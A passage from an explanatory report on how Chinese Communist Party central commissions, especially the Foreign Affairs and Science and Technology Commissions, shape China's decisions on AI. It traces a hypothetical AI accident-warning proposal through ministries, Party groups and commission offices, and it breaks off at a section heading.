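# Communist Party central commissions and China's decisions on AI

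## What is a Party central commission, and how does it stand over a ministry?

A central commission is a standing body of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee that sets and coordinates policy in one field, such as diplomacy or technology, across the ministries that work in it. China's ministries draft the country's rules on artificial intelligence (AI) and send officials to discuss the technology with other governments. The Party directs this work, and the central commissions are one of the main ways it does so. The commissions publish little about themselves, so any account of them has to combine published rules with inference.

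A hypothetical case shows why the commissions matter. An official from a Chinese ministry is two days into talks on AI with a foreign delegation. The other side proposes a new clause requiring each government to warn the other within 48 hours of a serious AI accident. The official sees no harm in it and suspects that the minister in Beijing would see none either, but does not accept it. Instead, the official promises that Beijing will study the wording and sends it home.

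That answer rests on two articles of the Party Constitution, which China Daily (2023) published in English. Article 16 reserves decisions on major national policies to the Central Committee. The Party organisation of a government department may make suggestions about them, but without authorisation it may not decide them or express views on them outside the Party. Under Article 17, a Party member who speaks for an organisation on a major issue, and wants to go beyond what it has already decided, must first refer the matter to that organisation or to the level above. Neither article mentions diplomacy, and whether a 48-hour warning counts as "major" is a matter of judgment. An official concerned about their career would probably assume that it does.

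### Two hierarchies and where they join

China's government and its ruling party each have their own hierarchy of offices. In the government, the State Council, the cabinet headed by the premier, oversees the ministries. It had 26 constituent departments in 2022, according to *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. The paper describes the State Council as officially responsible for implementing policies that the Party formulates.

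A National Congress meets every five years and elects the Central Committee, which had 204 full members in 2022. The Central Committee has to meet only once a year. It elects the Politburo (25 people in 2022), the Politburo Standing Committee (seven of those people) and the General Secretary, a post that Xi Jinping has held since 2012. Under Article 23 of the Party Constitution, the Politburo and the Standing Committee exercise the Central Committee's powers between its sessions. So for nearly all of the year, about two dozen people make the decisions that Article 16 reserves to the Central Committee, and the Standing Committee has the final say.

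Official documents often leave unclear which of these bodies has acted. They use the term "Party Centre", which the Party's 2020 regulations on the Central Committee do not define (Li 2020, *Appeal of Strategic Ambiguity on Party Centre*). Outsiders who read that the Party Centre has approved a policy may therefore not know who took part in the decision.

The Party and state hierarchies meet inside each ministry in a leading Party members group, or Party group. The 2019 regulations on these groups, published in Chinese by the state news agency Xinhua, provide that government departments should generally have one. A group usually has three to seven members, or up to nine in more senior bodies, and the head of the department normally serves as its secretary. The group decides the ministry's major questions, which are listed in Article 17 of the regulations. They include the important points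 in drafting laws, rules and major policy documents, as well as senior appointments, large projects and the use of large sums of money.

A Party group must obey the Party organisation that approved its creation, which for a ministry is the central leadership. As head of a government department, a minister answers to the premier, but he or she is normally also secretary of the ministry's Party group and in that role answers to the Party's leaders without going through the State Council as a government body. Li (2020), *Mapping the power of the Party Centre*, interprets the 2020 regulations as requiring the Party groups of state institutions to report to the Standing Committee every year.

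### Why Party rank matters more than a government title

At the top, the same people hold posts in both the Party and the government. In October 2026 Ding Xuexiang met the advisory board of Tsinghua University's business school, whose chairman is Tim Cook, to discuss the development and governance of AI. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) introduced Ding as a vice premier and only in the next paragraph as a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. A vice premier is a deputy to the premier, but Ding's seat on the Standing Committee also places Ding among the handful of people who can settle a question for the whole system. A vice premier without that seat would have much less influence.

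Because of these double posts, the Party does not have to command the government from outside. A leader can take part in a Party decision and then, as a government official, direct the ministries that carry it out.

Rank also matters when two parts of the state disagree. A minister and a provincial Party secretary hold the same bureaucratic rank, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission notes. Their interests may diverge, and central Party leaders have the final say. Two ministers are in much the same position. If one wants AI companies to report accidents and another fears the cost to industry, neither can overrule the other.

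China's foreign minister, for example, had much less say than counterparts in many other countries, according to the South China Morning Post's *Who are the players behind China's foreign policy?*, written before the 2018 reforms. The minister was one of many members of the Party group that coordinated diplomacy. The group's secretary general, a state councillor (a cabinet post above minister), was the country's top diplomat and outranked the foreign minister.

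### The parts of a commission

A central commission is a Party body led by someone senior enough to settle disputes among its members. Grünberg, in *The CCP's nerve center*, an analysis for the German research institute MERICS, describes a basic design that commissions share with the older bodies called leading small groups. The chair is usually the highest-ranking official, a director manages the work, and the other members represent the Party and state bodies with a stake in the subject. Because the chair outranks the members, none of them can directly challenge a decision made in the chair's name, so the commission can override disputes over responsibility, implementation or money. Grünberg calls the commissions "supra-ministries".

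A commission may also have one or more deputy heads. According to the South China Morning Post, the president led the old foreign affairs group, with the vice-president as deputy. Its members came from the Party's propaganda and international departments and from the ministries of foreign affairs, defence, public security, state security and commerce. Few membership lists are available. According to an undated essay from the research organisation ORCA, media in the People's Republic have listed the current members of a leading small group only once, when a Hong Kong newspaper named those of the group on Taiwan in 2003.

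Between meetings, a commission's work falls to its office, which the Party's regulations on its working bodies define as the permanent body that handles the commission's daily business. The regulations, revised in November 2025 and reproduced in Chinese by East China Normal University, allow the office to take on specific management duties of its own. They also provide that an office may sit inside a government body, or that a government body may take on the office's duties as a whole. The office of the Party's commission on law-based governance, for example, is at the Ministry of Justice, while the Ministry of Science and Technology as a whole serves as the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission.

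Despite their rank, the commissions lack legal means of enforcement, and no outside body oversees them, as noted in *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations*, an analysis by Hope, Johnson and colleagues for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research organisation. A company cannot look up a commission's decision as it would a statute. A body with legal powers, usually a ministry or the State Council, has to turn the decision into a rule that binds people outside the Party.

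The leadership has also told the commissions to stay within their remit. In June 2025 the Politburo reviewed regulations on the Central Committee's "decision-making, deliberative and coordinating institutions", the formal name for bodies of this kind. According to Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025), these bodies should plan, discuss and oversee major tasks, but "avoid taking over others' functions or overstepping boundaries". Hope and colleagues noted at the time that the official summary of the meeting did not make clear whether the regulations were already in force internally or still in draft.

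### From leading small groups to commissions

The Party has used leading small groups since at least the 1950s, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports. An early one, which grew from five members to ten, guided the 1955 campaign to "suppress counterrevolutionaries". As the Party moved towards collective leadership after Mao Zedong's death, the groups gradually focused more on policy, and different members of the Standing Committee led them. Many were temporary, such as the groups Grünberg mentions that managed preparations for the 2008 Olympic Games. Grünberg counts thousands of leading small groups across all levels of the Party and state. According to ORCA's essay, there were 39 known groups at the central level in 2015, 18 belonging to the Party and 21 to the State Council.

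Under Xi, the most important of these groups became permanent. Between 2013 and 2018 the Party converted its groups on national security, finance and economics, and foreign affairs into commissions, which rank higher, follow more formal procedures and have more power to coordinate policy. It also founded new bodies on subjects from cybersecurity to auditing. The largest step was the reorganisation plan of March 2018, which created or upgraded six commissions. The plan also moved some government functions into Party departments. The propaganda department, for instance, absorbed the state regulator of press, film and television.

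A second reorganisation in March 2023 added the Science and Technology Commission and a commission on finance. According to Hope and colleagues, they replaced coordinating bodies under the State Council, shifting control from the government's hierarchy to the Party's.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission attributes the change to Xi's wish to overcome ministries and local governments whose diverging interests obstructed central policy. Grünberg accepts that steering from the top works well for specific tasks, but thinks it reduces the flexibility that many observers credit for China's economic success. This judgment concerns the system as a whole, and neither work tests it on AI.

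### The commissions that touch AI

The Party has never published an official list of these bodies. Hope and colleagues used a list of ten from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, but that list omits the commissions on national security and the military. The table therefore names each commission's head and gives the date of the evidence.

| Commission | What it has to do with AI | Head |
|---|---|---|
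| Central Foreign Affairs Commission | Diplomacy, and so talks with other governments about AI | Xi Jinping (July 2025) |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Research and technology policy | Ding Xuexiang (July 2025) |
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | The internet and online services; its office is the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator | Cai Qi (July 2025) |
| Central National Security Commission | Threats to the state, above all domestic ones | Xi Jinping (before March 2023) |
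| Central Military Commission | The armed forces, including any use they make of AI | Xi Jinping (June 2025) |

Hope and colleagues name Ding and Cai directly. They report that Xi leads five of the ten bodies and name other people as heads of the other five, so by elimination Xi heads the Foreign Affairs Commission. ORCA's essay also names Xi as that commission's chair and is the source for the National Security Commission, but it was written while Li Keqiang was premier, a post he left in March 2023. Xinhua gave Xi's military post in its coverage of the June 2025 Politburo meeting.

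All five heads were probably still in place at the end of 2026, but this is unconfirmed. *From digital to embodied intelligence* (Lin and Chen, 2026), a July interview for the state-run Global Times, still described Xi as General Secretary and president. Ding still sat on the Standing Committee in October. Official reports seldom help confirm who holds the commission posts. When Ding called on the national science academies in July to apply AI to research, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026) gave his government title and Standing Committee seat but did not mention the commission.

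The Central Military Commission is a different kind of body from the other four commissions. The Party Constitution names it and gives its chair overall responsibility for its work, and it runs the armed forces, while the others coordinate civilian ministries. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, but it does not connect his call with the Central National Security Commission.

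### The path of one proposal

Suppose the 48-hour clause has reached Beijing. To honour it, China would need a rule requiring AI developers to report serious accidents quickly. The ministry decides to propose such a rule and to ask, in the same paper, for permission to accept the clause. The route below draws on several separate sets of Party regulations, and the links between them are inferred.

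1. Officials in the ministry write a draft, and the ministry's Party group discusses it, since the important points of a new rule are among the questions that the group must decide. The regulations that say so are public. The group's discussion and the draft at this stage would normally not be.

2. The ministry sounds out others with a stake in the matter: the internet regulator, the security ministries, the departments that look after industry. This is where a proposal can stall among equals. Chinese bodies do sometimes invite public comment on a draft rule, and then an outsider can read the text. The replies of other ministries, and any discussion of the foreign clause, would stay internal. A proposal of this weight would probably go to the State Council as well, either now or after the Party has approved it.

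3. The paper reaches a commission office. Which one is not obvious, because an accident warning between governments touches diplomacy, technology and security all at once. Under Article 19 of the regulations on working bodies, major decisions by such an office generally require research, consultation, expert assessment, a check of legality and a collective discussion. Offices housed in a ministry follow the same regulations by analogy. Article 10 sets a limit: a Party committee may not hand over to its working bodies the duties that it must perform itself. The office can therefore shape the paper, send it back or hold it, but the published rules give it no authority to take the leadership's decisions. Its files are closed.

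4. The commission takes up the proposal, at a meeting or perhaps by circulating the papers. If two ministries still disagree, the head can settle the matter by rank. Outsiders may learn that a meeting took place and what it discussed in general terms. They would not expect to see the papers or a record of who objected.

5. Some decisions go higher. In Li's reading of the 2020 regulations, the General Secretary directs the work of the coordinating bodies, which submit their decisions to the Standing Committee "if necessary". Li's summary does not say who judges the necessity. The General Secretary is the likeliest person, because the same regulations give that office sole power to call the Standing Committee's meetings and set their agenda. It has no veto there and no casting vote, but Li points out that it can delay a decision by its control over the timing. If the matter could affect the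 whole course of the country's development, the Standing Committee only deliberates and passes a proposal to the Politburo. A 48-hour warning would hardly qualify. Nothing obliges the leadership to announce that any of this has happened.

6. The answer comes back down. The ministry or the State Council issues the reporting rule, which has to be public if companies are to obey it. The official at the talks receives an instruction, which does not. The foreign delegation learns the result when the official returns to the table with a yes, a no or a different wording, and it may never find out which of the earlier steps produced it.

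## What does the Central Foreign Affairs Commission control?

A request that arises in talks with a foreign government, such as the 48-hour warning clause, would probably go first to the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. Its powers on paper are broad. Article 9 of the Foreign Relations Law, in force since 1 July 2023, makes "the central leading body for foreign affairs" responsible for policy making, deliberation and coordination in foreign relations. According to Xinhua's English text, *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023), this body also sets the state's foreign relations strategy and major policies and supervises how others carry them out.

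The law does not name the commission, but the commission is very likely the body it means. Cheung (2023), in *China's new Foreign Relations Law*, explains that "central" in Chinese political vocabulary implies a Party body, whereas government bodies are "national". The duties in Article 9 are also almost the same as the commission's tasks since 2018, which Sun (2022), in *Statement before the U.S.-China Economic & Security Review Commission*, lists as top-level design, coordination, general promotion and supervision of implementation. The article may cover other bodies too, since Cheung translates the phrase as "organizations" and Chinese nouns do not mark the plural. Cheung also writes "decision-making" where the official English has "policy making", which makes the article a stronger statement about where decisions belong.

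The same law leaves most of the visible work to the government. The State Council manages foreign affairs and concludes treaties, which the National People's Congress (the legislature) and its Standing Committee ratify. Under Article 14, the Foreign Ministry conducts foreign affairs and guides other departments' international exchanges. Under the same article, other departments hold their own talks within their fields, which would cover a technology ministry meeting foreign officials about AI. The law does not define which policies are "major" or set a procedure or deadline for referring questions to the central body.

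Cheung argues that Xi uses legislation to consolidate changes already made, especially those that were controversial inside the Party. Since the 1990s the Foreign Ministry had become powerful in its own right, and its staff saw themselves more as professional diplomats than as Party officials. In Cheung's view, Article 9 confirmed that they had lost that standing.

### From advisory group to commission

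The commission began as a group with no power to decide. Miller, in *The CCP Central Committee's Leading Small Groups*, dates the first foreign affairs group to 6 March 1958, under Chen Yi, the foreign minister. When the Central Committee reorganised it that June, its notice said there was only one "court of political planning", "not two". The notice left broad policy to the Politburo and concrete arrangements to the Secretariat, which ran the Party's daily business.

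The group collapsed with the rest of the leadership system in the Cultural Revolution of 1966, and the Party restored it in 1981. Sources disagree about who led it then. Miller lists Geng Biao as head until Li Xiannian took over in July 1983, while Wu (2021), in *Emergence of the Central Office of Foreign Affairs*, writes that Li led it from 1981. Premier Li Peng became head in 1988. Jiang Zemin probably took over in 1993, and each General Secretary since then has led the group.

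Much of the group's weakness lay in its office, whose history Wu traces. In the 1980s the office belonged to the State Council, had a small staff and advised the top leaders. Its directors later held the rank of deputy minister, while the foreign minister was a state councillor or even a Politburo member, so the office could hardly instruct the ministry. Other agencies reportedly bypassed it as well, according to The Diplomat's *In Xi's China, the Center Takes Control of Foreign Affairs* (2018), by Helena Legarda of MERICS.

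The office's first practical role was secret diplomacy. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, the Chinese leadership wanted discreet contact with the White House, and an obscure office was better suited to this than a ministry that had to be somewhat open with the international public. Liu Huaqiu, a deputy foreign minister who also held a post in the office, became the secret liaison with the Bush and Clinton administrations. He became the office's director in 1994. In 1998, Jiang dissolved the State Council's office and re-created it under the Party, with Liu still in charge and now holding the rank of full minister.

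Hu Jintao, who succeeded Jiang, had trouble controlling the Foreign Ministry, where Jiang still had influence. In 2005 Hu made Dai Bingguo director of the office and kept him in a ministry post as a check on the foreign minister. Early in Hu's second term Dai became a state councillor, and for the first time the director outranked the minister. Yang Jiechi, director from 2013, was also a state councillor and joined the Politburo in 2017.

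Most of the office's rise therefore came before the group became a commission in March 2018. Legarda describes a low-ranking office, "likely" housed in the Foreign Ministry, which fits the 1980s better than the years under Dai and Yang. In The Diplomat, she also called the commission's gain in rank only likely and warned that the upgrade could add another layer of bureaucracy.

The commission absorbed a separate leading small group on maritime rights, which brought diplomats and maritime security agencies under one coordinating body (Cabestan, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). Every director of the commission's office since the upgrade has also sat on the Politburo. No rule requires this (Cunningham 2025, *China's Foreign Affairs Apparatus Grapples with Succession Challenges*), but it looks deliberate.

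Sun interprets the new name differently. In Sun's view, "leading group" implies collective leadership, and by switching to "commission" the Party reduced the body's leading role and stressed implementation, consultation and coordination. The 2023 law counts against this reading because it puts policy making first among the body's duties.

### Who belongs to it

Official media have named only a few members. When the commission first met, on 15 May 2018, Xi was its head, Premier Li Keqiang was its deputy head and Vice-President Wang Qishan was a member. Two more members of the Politburo Standing Committee attended, but the official report did not make clear whether they belonged to the commission, as Han noted in *New Foreign Affairs Commission Sets Tone for China's Diplomacy* for the Chinese news outlet Caixin.

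Xi still chaired the commission in November 2025, according to Cunningham. Li Qiang became premier in 2023 and has presumably replaced Li Keqiang as deputy head. But the premier has not always held that post. Miller's tentative list for 2008 has Xi, who was then in line to succeed Hu, as deputy.

The rest of the membership is an informed guess. Cabestan and Sun both submitted statements for a US hearing on 27 January 2022, and both gave lists. Cabestan called the full membership unknown, thought it "probably" included ten more officials who sat there by virtue of their jobs, and cited a Chinese Wikipedia page as "moderately reliable". Sun listed 13 members besides the head and deputy, with no such warning. The two largely agree on which jobs carry a seat:

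- the ministers of foreign affairs, defence, commerce and state security;
- the heads of the Party's propaganda and international departments;
- the heads of the offices for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, overseas Chinese, and government information.

Sun also lists the minister of public security. Neither list includes the Science ministry, the Cyberspace Administration or the Planning commission. If the lists are right and the seats have not changed since 2022, the bodies that know most about AI have no regular place on the commission that oversees diplomacy. They would have to reach it through written advice, through its office or by invitation.

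### The office and the Foreign Ministry

Cabestan thinks the commission's office, rather than the full commission, holds most of the power. It is difficult to bring a dozen senior leaders together, and the commission seems to delegate many of its responsibilities.

According to Sun, the office holds its own consultations on a ministry's report before it puts a proposal to the top leader, and it can ask research institutes for studies when the ministries' reports are too thin. Its director can decide procedural and less important matters alone. A report can take time to reach the office because, inside the Foreign Ministry, it goes through department heads and a vice-minister to the minister. In one extreme case, a report passed through 99 officials.

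The best evidence on who decides what comes from insiders whom Sun quoted in earlier work. They described the system in 2011, when Dai ran the office. Ministries handled most procedural questions themselves, and Dai and the office had wide authority over those that reached them. Hu saw only what Dai could not decide with certainty, and the Standing Committee saw only what Hu could not decide alone.

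That describes the Hu era. Sun believes decision-making at the highest level has since changed, and finds it hard to imagine members of the Standing Committee challenging a decision by Xi. Cabestan likewise suspects that the Standing Committee "probably just" endorses what the Foreign Ministry has prepared and the office has finalised. If so, the commission might never discuss the 48-hour clause at a meeting. The director could approve it as a minor matter or take it to Xi.

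The office has to rely on others for most of its information. Its exact size is unknown, but Cabestan estimates that it has perhaps 100 to 200 people. The Foreign Ministry has far more staff and, according to Cunningham, 279 embassies and consulates.

| | Office of the commission | Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Party | Government, under the State Council |
| Rank of its head | Politburo member since 2018, by custom | Minister, almost always on the Central Committee |
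| Staff | Perhaps 100 to 200 | The largest foreign affairs bureaucracy, with 279 missions abroad |
| Main tasks | Coordinating agencies, settling lesser questions, preparing larger ones for the leader | Carrying out policy, advising on it, negotiating and concluding treaties |

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does more than implement policy. *Main Responsibilities of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, published by the ministry, lists advising the Central Committee and the State Council on diplomatic strategy, organising arms control negotiations, and examining other departments' requests to the State Council for instructions on foreign affairs. A technology ministry seeking approval for an AI agreement could therefore need the foreign ministry's support within the government before its request reached the Party's office. The list does not mention AI, but it does include reporting to higher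 authorities on science and technology.

Wu argues that the office has a much wider reach, coordinating the foreign contacts of the armed forces, local governments, companies and universities. Xi's programme of "greater diplomacy" treats foreign relations as work for the whole Party and society. Taken literally, Wu's claim would cover a Chinese AI company's dealings with foreign laboratories. Wu uses speeches and news reports to document the campaign directed at local governments, but offers little evidence that the office supervises companies in practice.

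Outsiders can be wrong even about who holds a post. In their statements for the same hearing, Cabestan said Liu Jianchao had been the office's deputy director since September 2018, while Sun named Le Yucheng as deputy director. Cabestan described Le as Liu's predecessor.

### Wang Yi's two posts

Wang Yi is both director of the commission's office and foreign minister. He first led the ministry from 2013 to 2022 and was then promoted to run the office. His successor as minister, Qin Gang, disappeared from public view after barely half a year in the job, and China reappointed Wang on 25 July 2023 (Reuters, *China replaces foreign minister Qin after mysterious absence*).

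Wang still held both posts at the end of 2026. On 13 November he met US participants in a political dialogue, and People's Daily's *China's top diplomat meets U.S. representatives attending political dialogue* (2026) identified him as director of the commission's office. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat holds talks with deputy PM of Luxembourg* (2026) identified him as foreign minister when he received Luxembourg's foreign minister on 3 December. Both reports mention his Politburo seat, but neither gives both posts.

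Normally the foreign minister is subordinate to the director of the office. Wang holds both positions, so a proposal he approves as minister goes up to an office he also runs. Its staff may still raise objections or consult other agencies, but this second review is less independent. Foreign governments benefit a little, since the minister they meet knows what the office is likely to accept and can take a question to Xi. Wang still cannot settle everything himself, because he does not sit on the Standing Committee and Xi chairs the commission.

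The double post seems to have been a temporary solution. Cunningham sees Wang's return as a sign that the Party had no obvious replacement for Qin. The shortage of candidates has since worsened. Liu Jianchao, by then head of the Party's International Department and a favourite to become foreign minister, was reportedly in detention from the summer of 2025. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, listed several options, including Wang keeping both posts until 2027.

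The Party Congress is due that year. Cunningham thinks the most likely new director is Liu Haixing, who now leads the International Department, though Wang might stay on. A less likely choice is a diplomat too junior for the Politburo. Appointing one would bring back some of the office's old weakness, because the director would have less authority over the ministers whose work it coordinates.

### Other bodies with a claim on foreign policy

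The commission shares its field with other Party bodies. Before Xi, according to Sun, it and the leading small group on national security were one organisation with two names and the same members. The National Security Commission, created in 2013, took over the national security work.

Sun believes that the newer security commission prevails when the two commissions overlap. By Sun's count, it had ten Politburo members besides its head and deputy, while the Foreign Affairs Commission had two. Sun gives the example of North Korea's nuclear programme, which is a diplomatic problem but also involves radiation, refugees and sanctions on Chinese banks, so the security commission has the stronger claim. Xi's definition of national security has eleven categories, including scientific and technological security and information security. An agreement on AI accidents could easily fall under both of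 these categories.

The count compares a security list from 2017 with a later one for foreign affairs, so the gap may have changed. Xi also chairs both commissions, and the other members' seniority matters little on questions he decides personally. It would matter more in preparing papers. Cabestan puts less weight on rank and more on the working relationship between the directors of the two offices. At the time, the directors were Yang Jiechi and Ding Xuexiang, who now heads the Science and Technology Commission.

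The armed forces also limit the commission's control. Cabestan doubts that the Central Military Commission shares all its information on capabilities and operations with the Foreign Affairs Commission. If Cabestan is right, diplomats who discuss military uses of AI may not know everything their own side has.

Trade also has its own channel. Vice Premier Liu He was leading trade negotiations in Washington the week the Foreign Affairs Commission first met. Liu ran the office of the Party's separate commission on finance and economics.

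### Public meetings and the question of AI

Cabestan found no announcement of another meeting between May 2018, when the first was held, and January 2022, though he allowed that the commission might have met in secret. Legarda estimated in The Diplomat that leading small groups met a few times a year at best. There is little sign of greater openness since. In November 2025, Cunningham still relied on the 2018 meeting for Xi's view of the commission's purpose.

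The 2018 announcement was general. Xi called for stronger centralised Party leadership over foreign affairs, warned of uncertainty abroad and promised to continue the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure. Wu reports that he also told local authorities to build up their own foreign affairs work. The published accounts record no vote, disagreement or instruction to a particular ministry.

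They do not mention AI either, and no other published agenda of the commission is available. Wang did discuss AI in July 2026, when he met a senior Russian official who had come to Shanghai to sign the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative. Wang offered to work with Russia on the "healthy, safe and orderly development" of AI. But Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets Russian senior official* (2026) identifies him as foreign minister and Politburo member, and does not mention the commission or its office. The November report that did use his Party title does not mention AI.

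This silence is weak evidence about whether the commission discusses AI, because the commission almost never publishes its agendas. The only known agenda dates from 2018, five years before China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative.

Article 9 of the law covers major foreign policy of every kind, so a major international commitment on AI should fall within the commission's remit. An analyst who traces a particular Chinese position on AI to one of the commission's meetings is inferring the link from that remit, because no record of the discussion has been published.

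## What did the 2023 reform change for science and technology policy?

In March 2023, the Party created the Science and Technology Commission in one step by merging several older groups, whereas the Foreign Affairs Commission took sixty years to grow out of an advisory group. Under the same plan, the Science ministry handed much of its work to other departments, and the rest of the ministry became the new commission's office. A science official who discusses AI with a foreign delegation now works for both a government ministry and a Party commission.

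Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*, see the 2023 commission as China's fourth attempt to respond to a foreign threat by creating a powerful technology body. From 1962, after the split with the Soviet Union, a commission led by Premier Zhou Enlai coordinated the work of 26 ministries and some 900 other organisations to build nuclear weapons and missiles. Similar bodies followed the Western sanctions of 1989 and the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. All three concentrated on a few strategic projects, most of them military. The 2023 commission also covers civilian research and its use in industry.

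The threat behind the 2023 reform was American restrictions on technology. Xiao Jie, an outgoing state councillor, attributed the science ministry's reorganisation to the "severe situation" of foreign competition and containment, according to the Asia Society's *Beijing’s Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States*. But much of the reform dealt with domestic complaints that predated the restrictions.

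### The system before March 2023

Until 2023, the State Council had the highest authority over science policy, according to Qian's (2023) *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System*, a briefing from the National University of Singapore. From 2018, its main coordinating body was a leading small group under Premier Li Keqiang. Vice Premier Liu He, a confidant of Xi, was the group's deputy head, and the science ministry housed its office.

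Qian notes that under the old system China met many targets of its science plan for 2006–2020, including ranking among the top five countries for patents and for citations of scientific papers. But it made too few breakthroughs in "chokepoint" technologies, for which it depended on foreign suppliers, and its basic research remained underdeveloped. Qian blames poor coordination between ministries and poor allocation of research money.

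Coordination was poor because the Science ministry had no authority over other ministries. Many of them ran their own research programmes, and the Science ministry had to negotiate for their support, as experts explained in Caixin's *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023). During the pandemic, for example, the Science ministry and the National Health Commission (a government department, despite its name) jointly managed research on drugs and vaccines. Xie Xiaoliang, whom Naughton and colleagues cite, thought this slowed the response to COVID-19.

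The problems with allocating funding came largely from the Science ministry. In 2020 it managed more than 40 billion yuan of research funds, the most of any central department. It planned the programmes, helped choose the projects and evaluated the results. Li Zhimin, a former head of a science centre at the education ministry, told Caixin it was illogical to "make plans, distribute money, and act as referee, athlete, and judge" at once.

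Scientists had been making this complaint for two decades. In 2004 the biologist Rao Yi and two co-authors argued in *Nature* that the ministry gave administrators power over experts but lacked the expertise to use it. According to Naughton and colleagues, the 2004 proposals were strikingly similar to the 2023 reform. A 2018 reorganisation was supposed to transfer project management to specialised agencies. But the ministry kept direct control of four of the eight resulting agencies, and its officials apparently went on supporting favoured projects and researchers.

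The 2023 plan moved the power to set priorities up to a Party body and the management of projects out to other departments. Qian describes decisions on research funds as "decentralised" under the new system. Accounts that treat the reform only as a transfer of power to the Party can miss this.

### The commission's tasks

The reform plan makes the commission the Central Committee's body for decisions and coordination in science and technology. China Policy, a consultancy that summarised the full text when Xinhua published it, lists six tasks:

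- guiding the national innovation system and its reform;
- studying and deliberating on major strategies, plans and policies;
- resolving major issues of strategic importance;
- determining the main national research tasks and projects;
- coordinating the use of national laboratories and similar institutions;
- coordinating the development of technology for both military and civilian use.

Under the reform's wording, the commission "determines" major research projects but only studies and deliberates on strategies. If the drafters chose these verbs carefully, the commission can decide on its own which projects the state will treat as strategic, but a new national strategy would still need approval from the Party's top leaders.

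According to Naughton and colleagues, the commission can issue documents and regulations in its own name, which a leading small group cannot do. Such a document can direct ministries but does not legally bind companies.

The commission replaced the leading small group under Li Keqiang and three others, which covered reform of the science system, the long-term science plan, and the construction of national laboratories. Liu had chaired the group on reform since 2018. The government has never published the long-term plan, which started in 2021 and runs for 15 years. Naughton and colleagues describe three of the four groups as part of the State Council's system and set aside the one on laboratories, about which little is public. That group's Chinese name begins with the word for "central", so it was probably a Party body already.

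The reform kept two national expert committees, one that advises on science policy and one on research ethics. Both had belonged to the State Council's leading group. Under the plan, they report directly to the commission as its expert committees, so scientists who advise nationally on research ethics now do so within the Party's hierarchy.

The commission's military role is the least clear. Naughton and colleagues expected it to represent mainly civilian interests and existing military groups to keep control of military research. An anonymous source in the South China Morning Post's *Mystery around China's new science and tech body a sign of secrecy* thought even the armed forces' own science and technology commission might come under it. More than a year later, Goodrich (2024) still listed the new commission's role in military research as unknown to outsiders in *Reading the Tea Leaves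 on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*.

The Asia Society describes two other Party commissions with a say in research, besides the science commission created in 2023. One oversees the use of civilian technology by the armed forces. The other, which Xi heads, is for "comprehensively deepening reform" and has discussed how China evaluates and commercialises research. The Party was already making science policy before the science commission existed. In September 2022, six months before the reorganisation, Xi chaired the reform commission meeting that adopted a policy on mobilising the whole country for key technologies.

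### What the Science ministry lost and kept

The plan distributed the ministry's functions among at least six other bodies. The table draws on Naughton and colleagues, Caixin, and Trivium China's *MoSTly done* (2023), which covers the official terms that followed in October 2023.

| Function of the Science ministry before 2023 | Where it went |
|---|---|
| Agricultural research and rural technology | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs |
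| Health and pharmaceutical research | National Health Commission |
| Technology for environmental protection | Ministry of Ecology and Environment |
| High-technology zones, technology markets, turning research into industry | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Attracting foreign experts | Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security |
| Managing most of its research grants | National Natural Science Foundation, which the Science ministry oversees indirectly |
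| Strategy, basic research policy, national laboratories, major national projects | Stayed |
| Supervising the agencies that manage grants, evaluating results | Stayed |

Caixin also names the Planning commission as a recipient, without specifying what it received.

Losing the high-technology zones was probably the most painful change for the Science ministry. In 2020, China's 169 zones produced 13.3 per cent of its GDP, and the companies in them accounted for 49 per cent of all business spending on research and development. The ministry did not own the zones, but it directed them through one of its centres, which gave it a network of subordinates who wanted to please it. According to some accounts that Naughton and colleagues cite, the transfer of the zones to the industry ministry was still in dispute in mid-2023.

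The ministry also gave up its last four grant-managing agencies, which together had about 24 billion yuan to spend on science in 2022. The smaller two went to the health and agriculture departments. The larger two, with nearly four-fifths of the money, went to the National Natural Science Foundation, a major state funder of basic research. The foundation is still close to the ministry. A foundation official sat in on a meeting of the ministry's Party group on 30 October 2026, according to *科技部党组召开会议传达学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神* (刘, 2026), a report in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily. So the ministry should no longer be choosing the projects, but it has kept some influence over the foundation.

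Several Chinese experts welcomed the foundation's larger role as a sign of support for basic research. Naughton and colleagues agree that the reform was partly meant to protect basic research, because the leadership's new emphasis on finished products would otherwise draw money away from it. Basic research made up 6.3 per cent of China's research spending in 2022, down from 6.5 per cent a year earlier, although the government had promised to reach 8 per cent by 2025.

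Other departments took months to agree on the details. The government did not publish new terms for the industry, health and environment departments until 13 October 2023, and Trivium China took the delay as evidence of internal bargaining. At that point, the government had not yet published the Science ministry's terms.

The ministry also gained duties under the plan, which requires it to strengthen its management of the whole "innovation chain", from research to production, and to promote what Chinese officials call the "new-style whole-of-nation system". Under this system, the government sets a target, usually a finished product, and makes one organisation responsible for reaching it. That organisation brings together the laboratories, universities and companies it needs. In a typical case, a state electronics group leads 21 participants in developing gallium nitride devices, semiconductors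 used in 5G base stations and in weapons. Eleven of the participants are companies, and only two of those are private.

Local governments have copied the model. Zhejiang province planned 50 such consortia between 2023 and 2027. The science ministry and the commission have to decide which consortia should receive national funding. Nobody has published a complete list.

### A ministry that is also a commission's office

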